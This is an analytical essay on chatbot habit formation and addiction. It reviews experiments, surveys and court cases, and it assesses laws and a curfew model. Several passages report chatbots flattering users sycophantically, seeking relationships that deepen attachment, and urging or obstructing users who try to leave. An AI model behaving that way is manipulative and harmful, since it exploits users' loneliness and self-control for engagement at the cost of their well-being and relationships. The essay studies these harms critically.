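The last row is the most worrying, but people chose how long to chat, so it isn't a randomized result. Suppose Ruth's boyfriend leaves her in the second week. She will probably chat more and be lonelier by the fourth week, but she might have been just as lonely without the chatbot. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but that doesn't correct for later events like the breakup.

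Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, report on the same experiment and find signs that the link runs both ways. People who had less contact with others at the start later chatted slightly more. People who chatted more also lost more contact over the month, but the correlation was −0.217, so time spent chatting accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in that change.

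The results for the voices compare people who chatted for equally long, but the voices themselves affected how long people chatted. The average was 4.35 minutes a day with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging voice. If longer chats make people lonelier, holding time constant will leave out some of the harm a voice causes.

The difference in minutes doesn't have this problem. People talked to the engaging voice about 11 percent longer than to the neutral one. This suggests that a chatbot's manner alone can raise engagement, though people may simply have enjoyed the engaging voice more.

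On average, participants were less lonely at the end of the month but had less contact with other people. Everyone in the experiment used a chatbot, so the holidays or the time of year could explain both changes.

Among people in the experiment who chatted a lot, those assigned impersonal topics became more dependent than those who chose their own. This suggests that companionship isn't the only concern, since a person can come to feel they need a chatbot for advice and explanations without treating it as a friend.

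### A small group of heavy users

Phang and colleagues also surveyed ChatGPT users through a pop-up on the website. They received 2,333 responses from randomly chosen users of ChatGPT's voice mode and 1,743 from heavy users, who had been among the top 1,000 users of voice mode on at least one day. Heavy users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and to be upset by changes in its voice or personality, but only a minority of either group considered it a friend. People chose whether to answer, so the survey may have missed those who were most attached or least interested.

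The researchers then had a language model look for signs of emotion in people's conversations, such as expressions of affection or requests for support. For each sign, most of the about 6,000 heavy users showed it in fewer than 1 percent of their conversations. The signs were common among the top tenth of these users, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations.

Over time, these signs mostly stayed level or became less common, though they increased for a few people. This seems to be only weak evidence against a growing habit. The researchers had picked people who were using voice mode unusually heavily, so some decline was likely anyway, and they tracked the emotional content of the chats rather than how much people chatted.

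OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, about 0.15 percent of users and 0.03 percent of messages showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These signs included an exclusive attachment that came at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. Platformer calculated that 0.15 percent of users was 1.2 million of the 800 million people who then used ChatGPT each week.

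Estimates of something this rare are very sensitive to errors. Suppose the true share is 0.05 percent, and OpenAI's system detects four in five of these people but also wrongly flags one in a thousand of everyone else. It would flag about 0.14 percent of people, and roughly 70 percent of those flags would be false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges it has to accept some false positives to catch enough real cases, and that its estimates may change a lot as its methods improve. OpenAI's figure also covers a single week, so more people would show signs at some point in a year.

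There seems to be no newer public estimate. At 1.2 billion weekly users, the same rate would mean 1.8 million people, but the rate may be different now because OpenAI changed how ChatGPT responds to such users the same month it published the rate. The signs also don't show whether people wanted to stop.

There seem to be no public figures on how much chatbot revenue comes from the heaviest users. Revenue is probably less concentrated than in gambling, because heavy users on a flat plan pay no more than light ones. Companion apps that sell extras could be different.

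### What companion users report

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, an app where people chat with invented characters, in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026). Only 11.8 percent said companionship was their main reason for using the app, but 51 percent described their chatbot in words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Of the 237 people who shared their chat histories, 93 percent had at least one companion-like conversation. Asking people why they use a chatbot may therefore miss many who use it as a companion.

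People who used the app mainly for companionship had lower well-being than other users. The coefficient was −0.48 when the researchers compared people who used chatbots equally intensely, and −0.22 when they instead compared people with equally large social networks.

For most users, more intense use went with higher well-being (a coefficient of 0.30), but for those who came mainly for companionship, there was almost no association (−0.01). Telling the chatbot personal things went with lower well-being for companionship users (−0.30) and slightly higher well-being for other users (0.08). These differences between the groups rest on only about 130 people, and they were not clear when the researchers instead identified companionship from people's descriptions of their chatbots.

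The researchers surveyed each person only once, so their data can't show whether distress or confiding in a chatbot came first. Someone in distress has more to confide, and many of the most personal chats were about emotional distress or suicidal thoughts. Diyi Yang, one of the researchers, said that in many cases people feel lonelier when they engage with AI (Stanford 2026). She may be right, but the survey can't establish this.

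People who had used Character.AI for longer also used it more intensely. Habit formation would produce this pattern, but it would also appear if people who didn't much like the app had already left.

Studies that follow the same people over time can partly deal with this. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that people who were more socially engaged with chatbots at first tended to remain so, and that this engagement was associated with lower well-being later. Less time with other people in person may partly explain the link. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, describes a 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries. Loneliness led people to seek companionship from chatbots, which seemed to make them lonelier. A two-year Aalto University study suggested that companions may comfort people at first and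 later pull them away from human relationships, according to HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*.

The timing makes it more plausible that chatbots cause some of the harm, but a divorce could still cause both loneliness and heavy use. Steady heavy use doesn't prove a habit either, since someone who loved fantasy stories in January will probably still love them in June.

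### Does flattery make friends less satisfying?

A chatbot could become harder to give up without getting any better if it made other people seem worse. Suppose Ruth values an evening on the phone with her sister at 10 and an evening with Marco, her AI companion, at 9, so she phones her sister. If months of easy sympathy from Marco lower the value of the call to 8, she will choose Marco instead, and her evenings will be worth 9 instead of 10. This is reinforcement because her gain from chatting with Marco instead of calling her sister has risen from −1 to 1.

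Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. In one experiment, 592 people discussed a personal problem with either a sycophantic chatbot, which affirmed their views, or a neutral one. They then imagined discussing it with somebody they would normally ask for advice. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot expected it to take more effort to make this person understand them (by 0.18 standard deviations). They were also more likely to feel that they had already talked about the problem enough (by 0.26).

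A longer experiment assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks, often about doing something unwise, such as neglecting sleep. The sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They also became almost as inclined to ask the chatbot for personal advice as to ask friends and family.

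The experiment assigned the sycophantic and neutral chatbots at random, so it is better evidence of cause than the surveys of companion users. But the group without a chatbot filled in only the first and last surveys, so the weekly ratings can't show whether the sycophantic chatbot made people less satisfied or the neutral one made them more satisfied.

The two groups spent nearly the same amount of time with other people. Any loss of human contact among real companion users may take longer than three weeks to appear or have other causes.

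The experiment doesn't clearly show that a habit stock built up, increased use, or faded after a break. The researchers fixed the number of conversations, so people couldn't respond by having more. They also didn't check whether satisfaction recovered afterwards.

If a tenth of the stock faded each day, steady use would bring it to 52 percent of its final level after one week and 89 percent after three, so the effect should grow by about 70 percent over those two weeks. People did feel increasingly understood by the sycophantic chatbot, even though it had no memory of earlier chats. But their greater willingness to ask it for advice appeared early and then persisted. This early change fits either a stock that builds up within days or a quick change of opinion about what chatbots are good for.

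In a final experiment, 500 people tried all three kinds of chatbot, and 54.6 percent most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. This seems to conflict with Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that people slightly dislike extra flattery. But Conlon and Schwardmann added flattery to an ordinary chatbot, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues removed affirming language from their neutral one. People may like about as much flattery as ordinary chatbots already give them.

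### Wanting more and liking less

The closest test of habit formation is Kirk and colleagues' (2025) *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted a model's internal activity to make its behavior toward users more or less relationship-seeking. They then randomly assigned 3,534 people to different versions in trials, some of which lasted four weeks.

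People liked the relationship-seeking versions at first, but the appeal declined over the four weeks, even as they showed more signs of attachment and grew more interested in seeking AI companionship in the future. In Chaloupka's terms, the falling enjoyment looks like tolerance and the growing desire looks like reinforcement. Four weeks of use had no detectable benefit for people's psychological or social health.

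This is much stronger evidence than a correlation between heavy use and loneliness, because the researchers controlled each person's exposure. But they measured desire as attachment and stated intentions. People who say they want a companion may not look for one, and those who find one may be glad they did.

Appeal and attachment were both highest when the model was moderately relationship-seeking. A company that tested several personalities and kept the most popular one would therefore probably end up with close to the most attachment, even without intending to. A test that lasted only a few days would also miss the later fall in enjoyment.

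### Is it an addiction?

Some people say they are addicted to chatbots. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 334 Reddit posts and comments about addictive chatbot use and found three patterns. Some people were absorbed in roleplay and fantasy worlds. Some had become attached to a chatbot as a friend or partner. Others kept asking questions, with each answer leading to another question.

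*Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?*, UBC's summary of the study, describes people who couldn't stop thinking about a chatbot, became anxious when they tried to quit, or let their work and relationships suffer. One kept deleting the app and downloading it again. This is closer to compulsive use than anything in the well-being surveys, because deleting the app shows that the person meant to stop. Some people who liked roleplay cut down by writing, drawing or playing games instead, while relationships with real people gave the most help to those attached to a chatbot.

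These posts can't show how common the problem is. The researchers searched for words such as "addiction" and "hooked", so they found people who already thought of their use that way. People who are happy with a chatbot have little reason to post in a forum about quitting, and neither do people who haven't noticed that they have a problem.

Critics doubt that "addiction" is the right word. *People are not becoming "AIholic"* warns against treating intensive or habitual use as a disorder without convincing evidence of impaired control and bad consequences. It counts at least four questionnaires for ChatGPT addiction, all modelled on the criteria for substance use disorders. Such a questionnaire could easily misclassify Ruth as addicted, because she often thinks about her Portuguese practice and would be annoyed to lose it, even though she is doing what she planned.

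*Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a 2026 review, notes that there is no official diagnosis of addiction to social chatbots. The studies it covers define the problem differently, with some borrowing from the psychiatric manual and others from research on gaming or social media, so their results are hard to compare. Vasiliu (2026), in *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, does not propose a new diagnosis but says early data suggest that attachment and instant rewards may contribute to compulsive use in vulnerable people. Montag and Becker (2026), in *Is generative AI use causing mental health problems?*, point out that psychological disorders have many genetic and environmental causes, so a chatbot is unlikely to be the sole cause.

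The critics seem right that nobody has established a distinct disorder. But the economic question remains open, because a person who isn't ill can still lose an hour's sleep every night to a habit they would pay to be rid of.

Chatbots can also help people. Khazanah Research Institute's *AI Companionship I* cites research in which an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 Americans who used general chatbots for emotional support, and followed some of them in a six-month study. Participants valued being able to talk at any hour without being judged. Some described becoming dependent, and many kept using the chatbots despite knowing the risks.

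Many of these people had few alternatives, so continuing despite known risks isn't necessarily compulsion. One couldn't afford $200 for therapy, while a chatbot subscription may cost $20 a month. Another wanted a person to talk to and didn't have one. Someone in that position may wish they had better options but not regret using the chatbot, and taking it away would leave them worse off.

### Which parts of the definition have researchers measured?

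| Part of the economic definition | Best evidence on chatbots | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Past use raises present desire | Randomized trials found growing attachment and intentions | Whether people actually use chatbots more |
| Tolerance | Enjoyment fell over four weeks in the same trials | Whether it continues to fall, and recovers after a break |
| Withdrawal | Accounts on Reddit | Randomized breaks from chatbots |
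| Present bias | Accounts of deleting and reinstalling apps | Planned use compared with actual use |
| Naivety | No direct measurement | People's forecasts compared with their later use |
| Harm to the future self | Small randomized effects on satisfaction with people, and correlations with well-being | Long trials with a group that uses no chatbot |

The evidence is strongest for habit formation, at least with chatbots designed to form relationships with users. It is weakest for self-control problems, which matter most for deciding whether use is compulsive. Offering chatbot users optional limits on their use, as in the social media experiment, would help fill that gap.

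The people most at risk would be hard to find, though. If OpenAI's 0.15 percent is roughly right, a random sample of 981 ChatGPT users would include one or two people with heightened attachment. To study 100 of them, researchers would need to screen about 67,000 users. The companies have enough users to do this, but an outside researcher would probably need their help.

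## Which rules would change the incentives?

Someone might stay up too late with a chatbot because they give tomorrow too little weight, because they never expected to get hooked, or because the company built the chatbot to keep them talking. A rule that addresses one cause may do nothing about the others.

### Matching the remedy to the problem

The textbook remedy for an internality is a charge equal to the harm that the user ignores, like the charge of 3.6 that got Ruth to bed on time. But users ignore different amounts of harm, so no single charge is right for all of them. Suppose one user in ten ignores $2 of harm an hour and the other nine ignore none. If everyone responds to prices in the same way, the best single charge is the average, 20 cents an hour, which removes only a tenth of the loss from overuse. If half of users ignored that $2, the best charge would be $1 an hour and would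 remove half of the loss.

A tax on the company can work at a much lower rate. In the earlier invented example, an extra hour earned an advertising-funded company 6 cents after serving costs. A tax of 6 cents an hour would remove its reason to prolong the chat, although Ruth would hardly notice a charge that small. The tax would also make her Portuguese practice less profitable to serve, so the company might offer less of it for free. And it wouldn't stop a subscription company from making her dependent, because that company earns its money when she renews, however many hours she chats.

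Self-set limits suit people who know they have trouble with self-control. Most people offered limits in the social media experiment used them, but Allcott and colleagues note that people rarely use the similar tools already on their phones, partly because companies make them hard to find in settings menus. The researchers suggest that lawmakers could make companies prompt users to set limits, or give everyone a default limit that they can change or turn off.

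The difficulty is deciding how easy a limit should be to override. If Ruth can never override it, she may abandon the tool after one bad night. If she can override it at once, as with most limits built into phones, it hardly restrains her. A short delay may be a good compromise. If temptation fades quickly, making her wait five minutes for more time lets her decide more calmly. Nobody yet knows how long the delay should be. For chatbots, the limit should probably be set on the phone rather than in one app, since Ruth could otherwise switch to a rival app.

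Naive users won't ask for a limit, so they need information first. It would be useful to tell Ruth that half of the people who chatted as much as she did in their first month were chatting for over an hour a night a year later. That would be more useful than telling her that she is talking to a machine, which doesn't help her predict her own behavior. Only the company has the records to work this out. Allcott and colleagues cite an experiment in which digital wellness courses reduced the signs of addiction that college students reported. But participants in their own study foresaw their habits and mostly ignored them, so information alone may not be enough.

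Design rules and liability act on the seller. A regulator can easily check compliance with a ban on a visible feature, such as a companion that begs users not to leave, but the company may replace it with something subtler. Liability covers features that no legislator has thought of. Suppose a feature earns a company $50 million and seriously harms 200 people, each of whom has a 10 percent chance of winning $6 million in court. The expected cost is $120 million, so even a company that cares only about money should drop the feature. But courts act after the harm, and companies have to guess what a jury will decide.

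Portability addresses lock-in. In the earlier example of companies competing for new users, hooking Ruth was profitable only if switching later would cost her at least $1. If she could take her chat history and her companion Marco's memories elsewhere, and that lowered the cost to 50 cents, no company would subsidize the habit. European data protection law already lets people move personal data they provided to a service, but not the model that gives Marco his personality. Portability could also backfire if Ruth used her exported memories to run two companions at once instead of switching, because the companies would then have more reason to compete for her time.

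### Why a limit on use can improve the product

A limit on how long people use a product, which Ichihashi and Kim call a digital curfew, can also change how companies design it. Several countries have tried something similar with games. In 2003 Thailand banned young people from playing online between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., and South Korea passed a similar law in 2011. In 2007 China told game companies to reduce or stop rewards after a certain number of hours.

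In the model, a company makes its app more addictive partly to win more of a user's free time, and a curfew leaves less of that time to win. The table shows this for the earlier example, in which Ruth has a free hour each evening. As before, d is addictiveness, and her surplus is what she gains minus the value of the time she spends.

| Limit on total use | d, one app | Surplus, one app | d, two rivals | Surplus, two rivals |
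|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.307 | 0 | 0.163 | 0.072 |
| About 42 minutes | 0 | 0.153 | 0.090 | 0.107 |
| 32 minutes | 0 | 0.147 | 0.056 | 0.113 |
| 10 minutes | 0 | 0.070 | 0.006 | 0.065 |

Ruth would choose to spend about 42 minutes with a single harmless app. If the law caps her use at that amount, a company without rivals makes its app harmless because that gets it the most time the cap allows. Ichihashi and Kim prove that this is the best possible outcome for her when there is only one app.

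With two rival companies, even a strict limit on total time doesn't make the apps completely harmless, because the companies still compete for the minutes that remain. The best limit in this example is about 32 minutes. A 10-minute limit makes the apps almost harmless but leaves Ruth slightly worse off than having no limit, because she loses time she would have enjoyed. If she had only 36 minutes free and one app, the company would have no reason to make it addictive, so a 10-minute limit would only hurt her, cutting her surplus from 0.151 to 0.070.

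A limit on each app works better when companies compete. If Ruth could spend at most 30 minutes on each of the two apps, neither company could take time from the other. Both would set d at zero, and her surplus would rise to 0.287, as it would if one company owned both apps. A limit on each app should help naive users too, whereas under a limit on total time the companies would still compete for their minutes.

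A limit Ruth sets for herself helps her keep to her plans, but it can't get her this benefit, because the company designs its app for millions of people and won't change it for one. A legal limit can change the app. In Ichihashi and Kim's model, nobody sets a limit voluntarily, although everyone could gain if they all did.

The right limit is hard to choose in practice because users differ. The model has one kind of user, so a regulator who knew her tastes could find the right limit. Real users include people with 36 minutes to spare and people who plan to practise Portuguese for two hours.

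### A cap that companies might welcome

Companies can sometimes gain from a rule against addictive design. Suppose two companies can each spend $1 million on training a chatbot to be clingier. If only one does it, that company takes $3 million of revenue from the other. If both do it, neither gains revenue and each has spent $1 million. Each company is better off spending the money whatever its rival does, so both spend it. A rule against this training would save each of them $1 million.

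Ichihashi and Kim prove that when addictive design costs enough, every company earns more under an industry-wide cap on addictiveness set at the level a common owner would choose. Users gain too. But that level is best for the companies, not necessarily for users. A common owner would still make its apps addictive if that got users to spend enough extra time on them, so the cap might be higher than users would like.

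Companies should therefore be most willing to give up expensive features that only move users from one chatbot to another. They have much less reason to give up a nightly notification, which costs little to send and may take time from users' sleep rather than from competing chatbots.

An agreement between rivals could also break competition law. American television stations followed a voluntary code that limited minutes of advertising per hour. The Justice Department sued in 1979, arguing that the limits restricted the supply of advertising time, and the broadcasters gave up the code in 1982. A cap on addictiveness seems easier to defend because it needn't raise prices, but AI companies would probably have trouble defending it by arguing that competition makes chatbots worse, even if economic theory supports them. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from an engineering society,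 which claimed that competition on price would lead to unsafe buildings.

The suspicion behind these laws is reasonable. Companies that meet to agree on notifications could also agree on prices or message limits, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether a cap protected users or profits. It would be safer for a legislature or regulator to set the cap. American companies are allowed to lobby together for such a rule, and they could obey it without an agreement between them.

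### The verdict against Meta and YouTube

Courts have begun to hold companies liable for addictive design. A 20-year-old woman, identified in court papers as K.G.M., sued over her use of Instagram and YouTube from a young age. According to CBS News, she said it had become addictive and contributed to depression, body dysmorphia and suicidal thoughts. TikTok and Snap, which she also sued, settled before the trial. On March 25, 2026, a Los Angeles jury found against Meta, which owns Instagram, and Google's YouTube.

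In Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026), jurors found that Meta's negligence in designing or operating Instagram was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M. They also found that Meta knew, or should have known, that Instagram was likely to be dangerous to minors and that users wouldn't realize it, yet failed to warn them adequately. The failure-to-warn finding depends on users being naive, in the economists' sense. A finding of negligent design doesn't require naivety, so in principle it could also protect someone who knows that an app is bad for her but can't stop.

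Colorado Public Radio's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (2026) reports that ten of the twelve jurors agreed on each claim, one more than the law required. The jury awarded $3 million for the harm and another $3 million as punishment, after finding that both companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud. It assigned 70 percent of the responsibility to Meta, which would owe $4.2 million, and 30 percent to YouTube, which would owe $1.8 million.

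These sums are tiny for such companies, but thousands of similar cases are pending. If 2,000 plaintiffs each won the same amount, the total would be $12 billion.

The main legal obstacle was Section 230, a 1996 law that shields American internet companies from liability for what other people post. K.G.M.'s lawyers therefore focused on features such as autoplay and endless feeds (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict*, 2026). In June, Judge Carolyn Kuhl denied the companies a new trial. She said that Section 230 doesn't address design choices and that the court had repeatedly told jurors not to consider content (Insurance Journal, 2026). She also rejected a free-speech defense under the First Amendment (MLex, *California judge declines to overturn social media addiction verdict*, 2026).

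Both companies appealed in July. Meta argues that the case improperly gets around Section 230 and the First Amendment, and that nobody can link teenagers' mental health to a single app. YouTube argued at the trial that it isn't a social media platform, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

A second Los Angeles test case ended without a verdict when Snap settled on November 2, after Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and TikTok had also settled, according to CBS News' *Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial*. In New Mexico, a jury imposed a $375 million penalty on Meta the day before the K.G.M. verdict. A judge later added $567 million and ordered the company to do more to protect young users, Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids* reports.

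The K.G.M. verdict came from one jury in one woman's case and doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning could plausibly apply to chatbots. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era* advises gaming, streaming and messaging companies to look for features that a plaintiff might call compulsive, and a chatbot's notifications would be an obvious candidate. Section 230 probably protects a chatbot company less than it protects Instagram, because the company's own model generates the replies.

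Design would be harder to separate from content in a chatbot, though. A jury can consider autoplay without judging the videos, but a chatbot's flattery and its messages urging users to stay consist of words, so the company could argue that a court was punishing speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida made a similar distinction in a lawsuit over a teenager's death. She let product liability claims against Character.AI proceed where they concerned defects in the app, but not where they concerned the ideas its characters expressed.

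Liability also changes what companies write down. A memo about making people addicted, like the one about Microsoft's Scout, could help a plaintiff. That gives companies a reason to avoid harmful features, but also to avoid studying whether their features do harm. A law requiring them to collect and share such evidence would reduce that problem.

### Laws on AI companions

California and New York have laws on companion chatbots. They mainly require warnings and a response to users in crisis, and do little to change companies' incentive to seek engagement.

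California's governor approved *Senate Bill No. 243* in October 2025. The law requires companies to tell users that a companion chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. Each year, companies must also tell the state how many users they referred to crisis services, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours to take a break. Users may sue companies under the law, according to Skadden's *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law* (2025).

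The bill originally went further. A July 2025 analysis for the California Legislature describes a clause that would have made companies take reasonable steps to stop companions from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use. Legislators removed this clause, the part most directly about engagement, before passing the bill. It was seriously flawed because a better chatbot also encourages more use, and the clause didn't distinguish features people value from features they would rather do without. A narrower clause might have banned only attempts to hold back a user who is trying to leave.

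New York's law, in effect since November 5, 2025, requires companies to tell all users at the start of a chat, and every three hours if it continues, that they aren't talking to a human. Companies must also have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026) describes the law's three-part definition of a companion: a chatbot that remembers users between sessions, asks them emotional questions without prompting, and keeps up a conversation about personal matters. A company could therefore escape the law by making its chatbot stop asking unprompted emotional questions, but this would also remove one of the ways a companion keeps people talking.

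The European Union has no law specifically on AI companions. Its AI Act bans manipulating people, or exploiting their age or disability, in ways that distort their behavior and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. This could cover extreme engagement-seeking, but half an hour of lost sleep probably wouldn't qualify. The Act also requires chatbots to make clear that they are AI. The EU's Digital Services Act deals with addictive design more directly. Allcott and colleagues note that in 2026 the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's design violated it. But that law focuses on services that spread users' posts or search the web, so it may not cover a private companion app.

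China's internet regulator proposed the most direct limits in its December 2025 draft rules for human-like AI services. The draft would forbid companies to design services with the goal of addicting users or replacing human contact. It would also require a reminder after two hours of continuous use and forbid companions to obstruct a user who wants to leave. A ban on a design goal is hard to enforce, since A/B tests can produce a clingy chatbot without anyone intending it. The rule about leaving is much easier to check, because an inspector can try to end a conversation and observe how the chatbot responds.

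| Measure | Warnings | Minors | Crisis response | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Yes | Break reminders for known minors | Yes | Only through the reminders |
| New York, companion law | Yes, for everyone | No special rules | Yes | No direct limit |
| EU, AI Act | Yes | Bans harmful exploitation of age | No | Only seriously harmful manipulation |
| China, December 2025 draft | Yes | Guardian consent for emotional companions | Yes | Bans on seeking dependence and obstructing exit |

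None of the four requires an age check that would determine in every case whether a user is a minor. None taxes use or requires companies to let users move a companion's memories to another service. California could learn more from its annual reports if companies also had to state how many hours their heaviest users spent chatting and how many tried to cut down.

### Break reminders and other voluntary steps

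Some companies have acted without waiting for a law. OpenAI added break reminders to long ChatGPT sessions in August 2025, and its parental controls let parents choose hours when a child can't use the chatbot. In November 2025, Character.AI took the much stronger step of barring under-18s from open-ended chats with its characters, which loses it users.

No published trial seems to have tested whether break reminders reduce chatbot use or help people sleep. A reminder every three hours would rarely reach anyone. If Ruth starts chatting at 10:00 at night and means to stop at 11:00, the first reminder will arrive at 1:00 in the morning. People in OpenAI's month-long experiment averaged about five minutes a day, so almost none of them would have seen one.

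A break reminder is also weaker than the limits in the social media experiment, which people set a day ahead, because users can dismiss it when they are most tempted. A reminder may still help someone who has lost track of time.

A company that earns money from long chats has little reason to find a reminder that works, but it could easily test one. It could show reminders to a random half of willing users, at times they had chosen that afternoon, and ask them the next morning whether they were glad to get the reminders. A regulator could require the company to publish the result.

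### What rules could cost

The people who use a product most aren't always the people it harms. In the social media experiment, self-control problems hardly affected some people's use but added more than an hour a day to other people's. A strict limit for everyone would take useful time from the first group to help the second. Allcott and colleagues therefore favor tools that let people choose how much help they get. The loss from a strict limit could be larger with chatbots, since a heavy user may be a student preparing for an exam or a widower with nobody else to talk to.

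Optional tools also partly answer the objection that limits are paternalistic. Imposing a limit on Ruth means assuming that her plan on Monday to go to bed was right and her choice on Thursday to stay up was wrong. That usually seems fair, but she may have learned something since Monday, such as that a friend has left her. If she sets the limit herself and can change it after a short delay, the decision remains hers.

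Letting users limit their own use doesn't work as well for children. Allcott and colleagues point out that adolescents may not have settled views about how much use is good for them, so they may not want limits. Australia has banned under-16s from major social media platforms, but the economists think it is unclear whether no use is better than unregulated use, because young people also benefit from these services.

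Evasion is a particular problem with companion apps because there are so many. Rijo cites a study of 4,346 companion apps by Deepsee.io, a firm that checks advertising quality. It found that 60 percent had store ratings that made them available to minors. Of 306 apps in both Apple's and Google's stores, 106 were rated 17+ in Apple's but open to minors in Google's. Companies supply the information for these ratings themselves, so a rule that protects only known minors gives them a reason to avoid finding out users' ages. Adults can get around a limit by switching to a foreign app or running a free model on their own computer.

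Rules can also protect large companies from small ones, as the tobacco settlement seems to have done. Rijo reports Appfigures data showing that the top tenth of 337 companion apps earned 89 percent of the revenue. If the same split applies to the $82 million the apps took in during the first half of 2025, the other 300 or so averaged about $30,000 each in those six months. A rule that cost every company $50,000 a year would take most of the average smaller app's revenue but would barely affect ChatGPT. Exempting small companies would solve that problem, but it would also exempt some of the apps that regulators know least about.
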